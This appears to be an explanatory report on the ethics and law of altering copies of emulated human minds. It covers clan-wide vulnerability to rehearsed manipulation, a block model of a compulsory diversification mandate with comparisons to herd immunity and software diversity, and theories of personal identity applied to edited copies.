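# Altering the copies of emulated people: consent, identity and rights over one's own mind

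## Emulated people, their copies, and why someone would alter them

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's brain as software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap whose definitions the field still uses, describes scanning a brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. This software is called an emulation. If it has a mind that thinks and feels, it is an emulated person, or what the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em" in *The Age of Em* (2016).

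Nobody can currently emulate a human brain. The largest brain map so far, announced in September in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), covers a male fruit fly, which has about 166,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human. An emulation also needs more than a wiring map. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists three required capabilities: recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running the model in a real or virtual body. The report found that no method had yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation must include. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or it might also need hormones, supporting cells and individual molecules.

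An emulation has to do more than a simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Sandberg and Bostrom express the difference formally. A rule f takes a system's internal state x and current input I to its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g turns the state into outward behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A simulation only has to match O, while an emulation also has to follow the same f, up to a relabelling of the states. They relax this requirement for brains, which are noisy and probably chaotic. A brain emulation would diverge from its original, but only in ways that the original might have diverged too.

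A law about altering emulated people raises moral questions only if emulation is possible and emulated people are conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no level of detail below which engineers could safely ignore what happens. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They name the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block among their opponents, and the economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), also thinks emulated people "wouldn't really be conscious anyway". Bostrom and Shulman exclude integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical organisation, because it implies that a perfect functional copy could have almost no consciousness.

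From here on, this report takes both assumptions as given. It also assumes, as Bostrom and Shulman argue, that two beings with the same abilities and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on. If the critics are right, altering a copy is software maintenance, because there is nobody there to refuse it.

### Copying, saving and editing a mind

Copying an emulated person, or em, is relatively easy. In Hanson's account, loading an existing em into blank hardware creates a new em with exactly the same memories and mental habits, whose experience diverges from that moment. An operator can pause an em by stopping the program between steps. When it restarts, she notices only that the clock has jumped. She can also run faster or slower than a human brain, depending on how much hardware she has.

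A saved state is a snapshot of a mind that can be run again. Hanson reckons that ems could afford to make one at least every five minutes of subjective time. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson gives the example of a surgeon who is saved after a full night's sleep. The rested copy performs the day's operations and is deleted when it tires, then the saved state is loaded again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. A template is a saved state used as the master for many copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines employers trying different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, then building the next template from whichever did best. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one original human a clan, and he expects clans to act together in money, law and politics.

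Editing is much harder because engineers could make an emulation without knowing how its parts add up to a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that they would need to know only the brain's low-level parts and the local rules those parts follow. So a company could own a working emulation of a woman and not know which of its billions of numbers make her generous. Hanson therefore assumes that only a limited set of tweaks would ever be useful. Shulman suggests that programmers could imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, but thinks most such experiments would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and that progress would depend on deleting the failures. Bostrom and Shulman expect more, including direct reprogramming of a digital mind's goals, but they are considering a later stage of technology, which may explain most of the disagreement. On the assumptions above,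 the failed emulations would also be people, which is a serious moral problem for anyone planning to edit people by the million through trial and error.

### Why identical copies share their weaknesses

Two copies in the same state, running by the same rule, respond to the same input in the same way, or with the same probabilities if the software adds random noise. An attacker who has stolen one copy can therefore use it to practise manipulating the others. The attacker loads the saved state and tries a lie, a threat or a flattering offer. If that fails, the attacker reloads the state and tries something else. The stolen copy remembers none of the failures, and the real targets get no warning. An ordinary swindler has only one or two attempts at each victim, and what works on one may not work on the next.

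Bostrom and Shulman argue in a single line that experiments on exact copies could expose psychological vulnerabilities and perfect attacks that would then work on "an entire copy clan". There is no emulation to test this on, but the method looks sound, because other writers recommend it for friendlier purposes. Shulman describes employers checking the loyalty of copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, describes people copying themselves to hear one argument from many different speakers and so find out which prejudices sway them. A thief who held the same file could run the same tests, so a single theft is enough to put a whole clan of identical copies at risk. Hanson expects most ems to fear mind-theft because it could lead to torture, slavery and exposed secrets.

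Bostrom and Shulman warn that in a world where most of the population is digital, security breaches "could risk mass murder or alteration". They also see a motive for such attacks: an attacker who hacks or replaces digital minds and leaves the hardware intact can take over what they produce, whereas massacring a human population destroys its production. They think cyberattacks might tend to exploit one vulnerability shared by many targets, with much of the expected damage coming from rare, very large events.

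One possible defence is to make the copies differ on purpose, though Bostrom and Shulman do not propose it. Their safeguards include stricter standards for informed consent, better cybersecurity, and restrictions on certain kinds of mental modification, which would tend to limit such changes. Their warning also lists alteration as a harm, alongside murder. They mean alteration by an attacker, but a government that altered people to protect them from alteration would still have to justify doing so.

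Altering copies' minds can only remove weaknesses in the minds themselves. If the flaw is in the program that runs the emulations, or in the locks on the data centre, every copy on that system is vulnerable, including those of other clans, and changing one woman's temperament would not fix it.

Copies also drift apart without anyone's help. If one has spent ten years as a harbour pilot and another has spent them as a tax inspector, a script perfected on the first could well fail on the second. No one knows how quickly copies diverge, and people do keep some vulnerabilities for life. New copies don't have the protection that divergence gives, and neither do copies whose employer reloads them from the same saved state each morning. Shulman expects close-knit groups of emulations to adopt this kind of reloading because it stops their values from drifting.

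Attackers may not be able to get hold of a copy at all. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the technology's risks seem strongly tied to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. If owners can enforce their rights over computing time, emulation looks comparatively safe, but if computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics. Hanson is more optimistic, observing that well-designed computers can be secure from theft, assault and disease. Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* quotes this remark and asks why ems should be any less vulnerable to computer viruses and similar threats than humans are to the ordinary equivalents. Nobody can settle this now. If Hanson is right, though, the case for altering anybody would be much weaker, because the attacker would have no copy to practise on.

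### What an alteration could be

In the notation above, an alteration is a deliberate edit to a copy's state x or rule f, made so that she no longer shares a weakness with the other copies. The edits people might propose vary widely in size, and an argument that works for a small edit may not work for a large one.

The smallest alteration is one that nobody can notice, including the copy herself. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise is practically indistinguishable from a way the original might have developed anyway, which suggests a natural limit for such changes. An engineer could slightly adjust millions of connection strengths and stay within that limit. It is doubtful that this would protect her. It might spoil an attack, such as a peculiar sequence of images, that depends on the exact fine detail of her brain, because very small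 disturbances do sometimes grow. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. But it would almost certainly do nothing against a swindle that works because she can't turn away a sick child. Anyone who proposes a change too small for the copies to notice needs to explain why it would hinder an attacker.

A medium-sized alteration is a shift in taste or mood that friends would remark on. An altered copy might go off coffee, become a little less cheerful, or be slower to trust strangers. Some of these shifts have no obvious bearing on security, but others, like the added wariness, would plausibly make a rehearsed approach fail.

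The largest edit changes her values or memories. She might no longer care about the cause a manipulator exploited, or no longer remember her brother's death, which a blackmailer knew how to use against her. This kind of edit is the most likely to remove a deep weakness, but she also loses the most by it. It may not leave her safer overall, because a large edit to a poorly understood mind could easily create a new weakness.

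When an edit is made matters as much as how large it is. If engineers edit the stored file before a copy first runs, the person who wakes up has never been any different, although she may remember the original's life. Editing a copy who is already running means pausing and restarting her, and by then she has her own plans and opinions and may have a view on being edited. A paused copy belongs in the same category because she has a life to go back to. Whoever controls the hardware could make the edit without asking her, which is part of the vulnerability of emulated minds that the philosopher Chomanski examines.

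### A million copies and a proposed law

Suppose a woman agreed to be scanned, turned out to be very good at her work, and now has a clan of 1,000,000 copies. Most are running, and some have been for years. The rest are files that have not yet been started. After an attack on another clan, a legislature considers a diversification mandate that would require every copy to be altered, whether or not she agrees. A regulator would choose the size of the alteration.

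There is no settled law or ethics for such a case. According to Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a publisher's release on Anders Sandberg's work on the ethics of emulation, he asks, among other questions, what legal, moral and personal status several emulations running in parallel would have. Someone judging the bill would do well to take the questions in the following order, because an early answer can make a later one unnecessary. If altering a tenth of the clan were enough, for instance, there might be enough volunteers that nobody would have to override a refusal.

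1. How many copies must the law alter to protect the clan, and how many can refuse before the protection fails?
2. Is an altered copy the same person as before, or has the law replaced her with someone else?
3. Does she still belong to her clan, with whatever money, standing and trust come with membership?
4. Who, if anyone, can consent on behalf of a copy that has not yet run?
5. What counts as consent from a copy that is already running on hardware that somebody else controls?
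6. What do rights over one's own mind protect, in particular mental integrity (the interest in not having others significantly interfere with one's mind without consent) and cognitive liberty (the claimed right to decide about one's own mental processes)?
7. If she understands all this and still says no, when may the law alter her anyway?

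## How many copies must be altered, and how many can refuse

A law that overrides refusals is hard to defend if the copies who would accept alteration are already enough to protect the clan. So a legislature needs to know how many copies must be altered to protect it. Bostrom and Shulman supply only the premise that an attack perfected on one exact copy would work on her whole clan. The arithmetic below applies that premise to the clan of 1,000,000.

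### Blocks of copies that fall together

We can divide the clan into blocks of copies who share a weakness, so that an attack that works on one copy in a block works on all of them. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be each block's share of the clan. If one attack takes exactly one block, the worst loss from one attack is the largest of these shares.

The expected loss depends on whom the attacker studies. If the attacker steals a copy at random, she comes from block i with probability sᵢ, and the attack then takes a share sᵢ of the clan. The expected loss is therefore the sum of the squared shares, s₁² + s₂² + …

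If all the copies are identical, there is one block, and both the worst and the expected loss are 100%. If the clan consists of five variants of equal size, the worst loss is 20% and the expected loss is 5 × 0.2², which is also 20%. If 200,000 copies stay as they are and each of the other 800,000 becomes unique, the worst loss is still 20%, but the expected loss falls to about 4%, nearly all of it from the unaltered block (0.2²).

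The last two arrangements can require the same number of alterations, 800,000, because one of the five variants can be the original. Making every altered copy unique helps only against an attacker who picks at random. A competent attacker would target the biggest block, which is probably also the easiest to study, since employers keep reloading its template. A cautious legislature should therefore plan around the worst loss. Giving every copy the same alteration would achieve very little, because the clan would still be a single block of a million people.

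### The share that has to change

Let L be the largest share of the clan that the legislature is willing to lose to one attack on the template. Let v be the share of the clan that engineers alter, and assume for now that the altered copies share no new weakness of their own. Some alterations will fail, so let p be the share of altered copies who remain vulnerable to the attack. The attack takes every unaltered copy, plus the altered copies on whom the alteration failed:

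loss = (1 − v) + pv = 1 − (1 − p)v

Keeping this at or below L requires

v ≥ (1 − L)/(1 − p)

Since v cannot be more than 1, the target is achievable only if p is at most L. The largest share that can refuse is 1 − v, which works out as (L − p)/(1 − p). For the clan of 1,000,000, the numbers are:

| Altered copies still vulnerable (p) | Refusals possible if L = 20% | Refusals possible if L = 50% |
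|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| 5% | 157,894 | 473,684 |
| 10% | 111,111 | 444,444 |
| 20% | 0 | 375,000 |
| 50% | target out of reach | 0 |

With L at 20%, a failure rate of only 10% nearly halves the number of people who can refuse. At a failure rate of 50%, even a total mandate misses the target, because half the clan would still fall to the attack after everyone had been through the procedure. That would be better than losing the whole clan, but a legislature that accepted it would be setting L at 50% and would have to defend that choice.

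If refusals stay below the limit, volunteers are enough. If p is above L, even compelling everybody doesn't reach the target. Compulsion could therefore be needed only in the narrow range between these cases, which matters for the legal test of necessity discussed later.

The formula also assumes that every unaltered copy is still vulnerable, but some may have lived such different lives that the attack no longer works on them. If this is true of 400,000 copies and p is zero, the law requires 400,000 alterations instead of 800,000, all of them among the copies who are still vulnerable.

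### Whether enough copies would volunteer

When an ordinary population is asked for volunteers, some people accept and others refuse. The members of a clan might all give the same answer, because exact copies respond alike. A legislature that polled a freshly loaded clan could easily get a million acceptances or a million refusals. Copies who have grown less alike are the most likely to disagree with each other, but they may also need the alteration least.

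A woman who refuses guaranteed alteration might accept a lottery that gives her an 80% chance of it and leaves the other 20% of the clan as they were. If she agrees, so do all her exact copies, and the draw then divides a group whose members all held the same opinion. If she refuses even the lottery, so do they, and the law has to override a very large number of people who can't be described as a stubborn minority.

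### How far the comparison with vaccination goes

Epidemiologists use a formula of the same shape. Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, give the critical vaccination coverage, the share of a population that must receive a vaccine before an infection declines, as

V = (1 − 1/R₀)/E

Here R₀ is the number of people a typical case infects when nobody is immune, and E is the vaccine's effectiveness at blocking transmission. Replacing 1/R₀ with L and E with 1 − p gives the formula for the clan. An infection with R₀ = 5 and a perfect vaccine needs 80% coverage, just as the clan needs 80% alteration when L is 20% and every alteration works. If E is below 1 − 1/R₀, vaccinating everybody will not eliminate the infection, just as trying to alter every copy is not enough when p exceeds L. In the model in *Evaluating human papillomavirus vaccination programs in Canada*, for example, vaccination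 cannot eradicate the targeted virus types if its efficacy is below 77%.

But R₀ describes how an infection spreads in a particular population, while L is a political choice. When coverage passes the critical level, each case infects fewer than one other person on average and the outbreak shrinks. The clan has no such turning point at 80%. With p at zero, each refusal after the 200,000th adds one copy to the worst loss. A minister who called 20% a "threshold" and warned of disaster beyond it would wrongly imply that refusals have a tipping point, as epidemics do.

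Vaccination and alteration also benefit different people. Fine and colleagues show that in a simple model with R₀ = 3 and a perfect vaccine, an unvaccinated person's expected lifetime risk is zero if coverage stays above 67%. She can be what Fine and colleagues call a freeloader, because other people's vaccinations protect her. An unaltered copy gets no such protection from an attack on the template, which succeeds against her however many of the others have changed. A successful alteration protects the copy who accepts it, and refusing adds only one copy to the clan's losses.

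If the attacker picks at random, refusing does put other copies at some risk. Each of the 200,000 unaltered copies has a 20% chance of being compromised in the next attack. One who leaves the block for a unique variant reduces her own risk by almost 20 percentage points. She also makes an attack on the old block slightly less likely, which reduces the risk to each of the remaining 199,999 by one in a million. Together, those reductions exactly equal her own. So half the benefit of her alteration goes to other members of the clan, and that is the most favourable case for the mandate in this model.

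Outsiders may have a better complaint against her. If an attacker could take over 200,000 copies who run hospitals and reservoirs, patients and towns would suffer as well. This is a reason to consider where the unaltered copies work as well as how many there are. Two hundred thousand refusals might be tolerable if they were scattered across the economy, but not if they were all in one power company.

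### What happened when engineers diversified software

Computer security researchers have proposed protecting copies by making them differ. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) observed that manufacturers were producing huge numbers of identical machines, so an attack developed on one would probably work on thousands. They suggested randomising whatever a program's specification leaves open, so that machines would behave identically for users but differ in the internal details an attacker encounters.

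Forrest and colleagues tried this against a buffer overflow, an attack that feeds a program more input than it has set aside room for. The excess spills into neighbouring memory and overwrites the address of the instruction the program will run next, which lets the attacker take control. The attacker has to know how far away that address is, so the researchers modified a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, to add a random 8 to 64 bytes of padding to the larger blocks of memory. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program and made almost no difference to speed in their tests. The padded programs still had the flaw, but each was, as they put it, "vulnerable in ways different from every other computer".

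Their method depends on separating what a program must do, which its specification lists, from everything that is free to vary. That separation is very hard to make for a person. Nobody has a specification of a woman that marks her slowness to trust strangers as essential and her taste for coffee as arbitrary. Forrest and colleagues also warned that diversity can't fix flaws in the specification itself. The swindle that works because she can't turn away a sick child exploits a flaw of this kind, since helping the child is part of who she is.

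In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) turned the idea into a proposal for regulation. Microsoft Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States, and self-spreading programs called worms had recently attacked millions of Windows machines. They argued that extra machines are no help as backups if one attack can reach them all. They proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. In the notation above, this caps the largest block at L = 50%. The cap would have changed what organisations bought, but it would not have required altering anyone's mind.

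Two years later, Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* reported no great rush to diversify. It also gave the case for uniformity, which is that risk can be managed consistently when all machines are alike. This applies quite well to a clan. If one copy discovers a swindle, a warning that works on her should work on every copy in the same state, and a warning interferes much less than an edit. But it only helps after somebody has noticed the attack.

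The block model assumes that an attack takes a whole block at once. If an attack instead spread like a worm, from captured copies to their contacts, altering one person could protect others by breaking a chain of transmission, which would make the comparison with vaccination closer. There might even be a real tipping point. Geer cites Sean Gorman of George Mason University, who found that things got sharply worse once one platform reached 43% of the communicating machines. That figure comes from computer networks, and there is no reason to expect the same one for emulated people.

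### Weaknesses that survive, and new ones

Later research mostly supports diversity as a defence, but gives little reason to assume that p is close to zero. *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Han, Gao and Deng, 2009) examined vulnerabilities published in 2007 and concluded that combining different off-the-shelf products was effective for detecting intrusions. Those products were developed separately and differ far more than lightly edited copies would. *SoK* (Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, 2014), a survey of automated methods, points out that two variants can differ in their details and still be vulnerable to the same attack.

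How much two copies differ can also be a misleading guide to safety. Attackers often build attacks from fragments of the victim program's own code. *ROP Gadget Prevalence and Survival Under Compiler-based Binary Diversification Schemes* reports that a small set of variants eliminated 90–99% of the fragments an attacker could reuse across them, but that the remainder might still be enough for an effective attack. Removing 99% of what two copies have in common therefore does not reduce p to 1%.

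Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested which kinds of difference between programs most improve reliability. They collected thousands of programs written by people and AI language models for the same three tasks, then paired them so that a pair failed only if both programs failed on the same input. Failures overlapped in both groups because different authors tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Forcing a deeper difference helped much more than pairing programs at random. On one task, random pairs of AI-written programs were about 4,800 times as reliable as single programs, while pairs with one program in C++ and one in Java were about 44,000 times as reliable. The study covered accidental errors in small programming exercises, and its largest ratios are fragile, so it can't supply a value of p for attacks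 on minds. If the general pattern carries over, though, small random edits will protect a clan less than deep ones. Deep edits also take the most from a copy, whereas a program loses nothing by being written in another language.

Alteration can add weaknesses too. Geer and colleagues note that in sufficiently complex software, fixing a known flaw is likely to introduce an unknown one. *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of diversity techniques that are safe on their own but vulnerable when combined. Larsen and colleagues also warn that a diversifying tool becomes a prominent target when every system has to host it.

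The block model can include new flaws introduced by the editing procedure. Suppose the procedure leaves the same flaw in a share q of the altered copies. An attack on that flaw takes qv of the clan, so the law has to keep qv below L as well. If q is 30%, altering everyone exposes 300,000 people to a single attack, which breaks a 20% limit. If the procedure leaves the flaw in everyone it alters, a total mandate puts the whole clan back in one block, and only copies who had refused would escape. This is a reason to leave some copies unaltered even if all of them consent.

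### What nobody can measure yet

The legislature can choose L, but it would have to estimate p, q and the block sizes, which nobody can currently do for minds. Even for software, Larsen and colleagues say the study of how diversity affects an attacker's effort is in its infancy. Researchers rely on substitute measures, such as counting possible variants or showing that one known attack stops working. Coffman and Gearhart (2019) say software diversity is not a cybersecurity panacea because its effectiveness is hard to measure reliably.

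Measuring p in emulated people would itself be a moral problem, because the obvious way to do it is to alter some copies, who are people, and try the lies, threats and blackmail on them. The records would also show attackers which approaches work. The result would go out of date, too. Larsen and colleagues observe that an attacker could collect several diversified programs and look for what they still have in common. An attacker who stole a few hundred altered copies could do the same, and keep only the approaches that worked on most of them. An estimate of p based on old attacks would then be too low.

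A regulator might respond to this uncertainty by altering everyone, but that is harder to justify than vaccinating everyone. Fine and colleagues think vaccination managers should usually aim for 100% coverage because real populations are messier than the formulas. An unnecessary dose of a well-tested vaccine usually does the recipient little harm, but an unnecessary alteration alters someone's mind for no benefit. Altering everyone also leaves no unaltered copies in reserve if the procedure is flawed. The uncertainty is large enough to determine whether any copies can safely refuse. With L at 20%, almost 158,000 copies can refuse without endangering the target if p is 5%, but if p is 25%, the law could override every refusal in the clan and still miss the target.

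## Whether an altered copy is the same person

If altering a copy ended one person and created another, a legislature that passed the diversification mandate would be killing the people it wanted to protect. If the same person survives the alteration, the mandate is closer to compulsory surgery, which is serious but much easier to defend.

"Same" has two senses, which Parfit (1984) separates in *Reasons and Persons* with billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. If he paints one of them red, it no longer looks as it did, but it is still the same ball. Philosophers call this numerical identity. New copies from a template are like the two white balls. An altered copy seems like the painted ball, unless the alteration is of a kind that destroys the thing it changes, as an artist destroys a self-portrait by repainting it until it shows his father.

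We can compare an altered copy with two earlier people: the original woman, whose brain the engineers scanned, and the copy who was running just before the edit. We can also ask whether the edit preserves what matters in survival, meaning whatever gives someone reason to care about a future life as her own. If engineers edit a stored file that has never run, the edit replaces no earlier copy, and we can compare the altered copy only with the original woman. A copy who is already running will care much more about whether she herself will wake up after the edit than about whether the altered copy is the same person as the original woman.

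### Bodies, brains and hardware

Animalists hold that a human person is an organism. Scanning an organism doesn't move it into a computer, so on this view no emulation is the person who was scanned. What Parfit calls the Physical Criterion leads to the same conclusion. It says that a person today is the same as a past person if and only if enough of the past person's brain still exists as the brain of a living person, and this continuity hasn't branched. Parfit's test case is a teletransporter that records the state of every cell in a traveller's body while destroying it. A machine on Mars then builds a replica from new matter. Believers in the Physical Criterion think the traveller dies, and they would think the same of someone who continues only as software. The size of an alteration would make no difference, because even an unaltered copy wouldn't be the original person.

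Neither view was designed for people without brains, so neither settles whether a running copy survives an edit. The obvious extension is to treat the copy's hardware as her brain. She would then survive any edit as long as the same hardware kept supporting a mind. An argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams, which Parfit retells, makes this easier to believe. A surgeon tells his prisoner that he will hurt him and, during the pain, flip switches that wipe the prisoner's memories, then give him Napoleon's memories, and then Napoleon's character. None of these changes seems to give the prisoner a reason to stop dreading the pain. Similarly, if a copy learns that engineers will rewrite her values on Thursday and that whoever is running on her hardware on Friday will be in agony, she will probably still dread Friday.

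On the hardware view, moving an emulated person unaltered to a new machine would kill her, but turning her into Napoleon on the old one would not. People who often move between machines could hardly live by that view. Parfit addresses a similar difficulty with Thomas Nagel's view that a person is essentially her brain. Nagel imagines a community in which, once a year, everyone over 30 enters a machine that destroys the body and produces a youthful replica. He calls an individual who continues through such a series of brains a series-person. Parfit argues that even if Nagel is right about persons, we would do better to think of ourselves as series-persons, because the links between the successive minds matter more than any particular brain. This advice suits emulated people even better than it suits us, so a legislature should probably give the hardware little weight.

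### Continuity of mind

Psychological theories begin with direct connections between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or keeping a belief, a desire or a character trait. Psychological connectedness consists of these connections, which can be many or few. Parfit admits that nobody can define precisely how many are needed for someone to be the same person from one day to the next. But he proposes that it is enough to have at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. He calls this strong connectedness.

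Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of 60 may remember little of being 20, but she is continuous with her younger self if each day was strongly connected to the day before. In an earlier essay, Parfit (1973) defined continuity so that it has no degrees, and compared it to being "related to" someone. On the Psychological Criterion, a later person is the same person as an earlier one if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched.

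Leaving the cause aside for now, nearly every edit a regulator might consider making to a running copy would pass this test. An unnoticeable edit leaves almost all her connections intact. A medium-sized one might put her off coffee and make her slower to trust strangers, but she would still have thousands of memories, plans and habits from the day before. Even most large edits pass. Deleting the memory of her brother's death would disturb other memories and feelings that depend on it, but these make up far less than half of her connections to the day before. Engineers would have to rewrite most of her to put her survival in doubt. Even then, the test wouldn't settle whether she had survived, because Parfit says that half the connections are enough but not that slightly fewer are too few.

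The condition about branching comes from cases of fission, in which one person continues as two. Parfit imagines that he is one of three identical triplets, and that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into the body of one of his brothers. Both patients wake up with his character and seem to remember his life. They are two different people, so they can't both be him, and neither is a better candidate than the other. Parfit concludes that the best description is that neither is him. Pruss (2006), in *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, explains that on psychological theories, a woman survives if her memories and personality go into another brain while her own is destroyed, provided nobody makes any other copies. A clan of a million doesn't meet that condition, so on these theories none of its members was the original woman even before any alteration.

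The other members of the clan do not count as branches of a copy who has been running for years. Parfit describes a community that reproduces by dividing, starting with a woman called Eve. Descendants on different branches are each continuous with Eve, but not with each other. Similarly, a copy who has spent ten years as a harbour pilot has ten years of life that nobody else in the clan shares.

On the Psychological Criterion, whether an altered copy is the same person can depend on whether her earlier saved state is also running. Suppose a regulator saves an emulated pilot on Monday and alters her on Tuesday. On Wednesday the edit seems to have gone badly, so a technician starts Monday's saved state without stopping the altered copy. Two people now continue Monday's pilot, and the criterion allows only one, so neither of them is her. If the technician hadn't started the saved state, the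 altered copy would have been the pilot. Williams objects to theories like this because he thinks whether a future person is me should depend only on the relation between the two of us, and not on what happens to anyone else. He also thinks that something as important as identity shouldn't depend on a trivial fact. Parfit finds both requirements plausible but argues that no plausible criterion of identity can meet them both. If a legislature relied on the Psychological Criterion, the number of people its law ended would depend partly on its policy for backups.

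### Other ways to handle branching

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory gives a different answer about the pilot. On his view, an earlier person continues as whichever later person is her closest continuer, provided that person is close enough and no one else is equally close. The restored copy is closer to Monday's pilot than the altered copy is, so the restored copy is the pilot and the altered copy is somebody else. The theory has a stranger consequence for the whole clan. If the original woman has died, her many fresh, identical copies are tied, and none of them is her. If engineers then altered all but one, the tie would break, and the unaltered copy would become the original woman even though nothing had happened to that copy.

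David Lewis avoids ties by counting people differently. As Parfit reports his proposal, two people share a body even before it divides. By the same reasoning, a million people shared the original woman's body before the scan, much as two roads can share a stretch before they separate. Each copy actually lived the childhood she remembers, and an altered copy is one whose later life includes an edit. If the pilot's saved state is restarted, no one ceases to exist, and two people had simply been sharing her life until Monday. The drawback is that the number of people who lay down in the scanner depends on how many copies someone later makes. Parfit calls the proposal elegant and ingenious but denies that it solves the problem.

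Michael Cerullo defends branching identity, the view that one person can have several genuine continuations. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes whole brain emulation, has published a defence of the same view for cases where the original brain survives the scan. On this view, every copy continues the original woman, and both the altered and the restored copy continue the pilot. This doesn't make copies expendable, since some proponents think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person whose termination would be a death (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*).

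Branching identity can't be numerical identity in the ordinary sense. If the pilot is the same person as both the altered copy and the restored copy, then the two copies are the same person as each other. But they could play tennis against each other, so they are two people. It seems better to say that each copy has the relation to the pilot that makes survival worth having, which is close to Parfit's position.

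The philosopher Mark Walker, in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, allows identity to branch by distinguishing types from tokens. A novel is a type, and its printed copies are tokens. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading a mind is possible only if the mind is an abstract object of this kind, which could have many instances. An altered copy would then resemble a revised edition. A novel remains the same after a misprint is corrected, but may not if its last six chapters are replaced. Similarly, a small edit would leave the copy a token of the same type, but a large one might not, depending on how broadly we define the type.

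Treating a person as a type is a convenient way to keep records of a clan, but it gives little comfort to the woman whose mind the engineers are about to edit. Parfit points out that a type, in one sense of the word, would survive the destruction of the universe, as the number nine would. A type also can't love anybody. If engineers altered or deleted every copy in the clan, the type would still exist, but each woman would still have been altered or deleted.

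### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit draws a more radical lesson from fission. He would survive if surgeons transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other. If they successfully transplanted both halves, he would have the same relation to each resulting person as he would have had to a single survivor, so he asks how a double success could be a failure. Neither person would be him, but he thinks he should regard the operation as about as good as ordinary survival.

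He puts this as a formula, PI = R + U. PI is personal identity, R is psychological connectedness or continuity or both, and U is uniqueness, meaning that R holds between one present person and only one future person. Uniqueness depends on what happens to other people, so he argues that it can add only a little to the value of R. If he is right, the technician who starts the pilot's saved state on Wednesday does the altered copy no great harm, and the important question is how much of R the edit removed. Unlike the question about identity, this one can have an answer such as "most of it" or "hardly any".

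Parfit's Combined Spectrum supports the same conclusion. Parfit imagines a range of operations in which scientists replace more and more of his cells with cells like those of Greta Garbo at the age of 30. At one end they do nothing, and near that end he has a few of Garbo's memories and has begun to enjoy acting. At the far end they destroy him and build a replica of her, who clearly isn't Parfit. Either there is a sharp line somewhere, so that a few cells make the difference between life and death, or there are cases in the middle where "Will that be me?" has no answer. Parfit finds the sharp line much harder to believe in. This is also his best reply to Williams, whose argument suggests that the patient survives however much his mind changes. For an emulated woman, engineers would produce the spectrum by changing the numbers in her file a few at a time, although many of the files in between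 might not work as minds.

Parfit says that the value of surviving with only some of the connections to his earlier self depends both on how many remain and on what he thinks of the features he would lose or gain. Keeping nine-tenths of them is therefore not simply nine-tenths as good as ordinary survival. If hypnosis rid him of his laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, he would be less connected to his earlier self and better off. But if only the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner gave his life meaning, becoming a tone-deaf floating voter might be nearly as bad as death.

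This is a problem for a regulator who wants to limit alterations by size. In our example, a swindler exploits her inability to turn away a sick child. That weakness may be a tiny fraction of her connections and also the thing she values most about herself. A regulator would have to ask her to find this out, because measuring the file wouldn't reveal it.

Editing a file before it first runs takes nothing from anyone already running. The original woman, if she is alive, may think the altered copies continue her life less well than unaltered ones would have. Whether an altered copy can complain about having been altered before her life started is an instance of the non-identity problem, which belongs with the question of consent before a copy first runs.

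Most of this reasoning assumes that personal identity consists only of physical and psychological facts of the kinds described above. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, accepts that this may be right but draws an analogy with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about DNA, people could reasonably have thought that being a child's father consisted only of acting as the father and being accepted as such by others. Biologists then discovered a further fact that many people care about. Kent thinks a future science of consciousness might likewise reveal a further fact about identity, and might even suggest that a person can have only one successor. Nobody has found such a fact, so legislatures can't base laws on it.

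The table applies these views to the clan. If engineers edit a file before it runs, only the column about the original woman applies.

| View | Is an altered copy the original woman? | Does a running copy survive a small or medium edit? | Does she survive a large edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism and the Physical Criterion | No, and neither is an unaltered copy | Yes, if hardware counts as her brain | Yes, on the same condition |
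| Psychological continuity without branching | No, once a second copy runs | Yes, unless her saved state also runs | Usually, on the same condition; unclear if most connections go |
| Nozick's closest continuer | Only if she is closer than every rival | Yes, unless her saved state also runs | Only if she is still close enough and has no closer rival |
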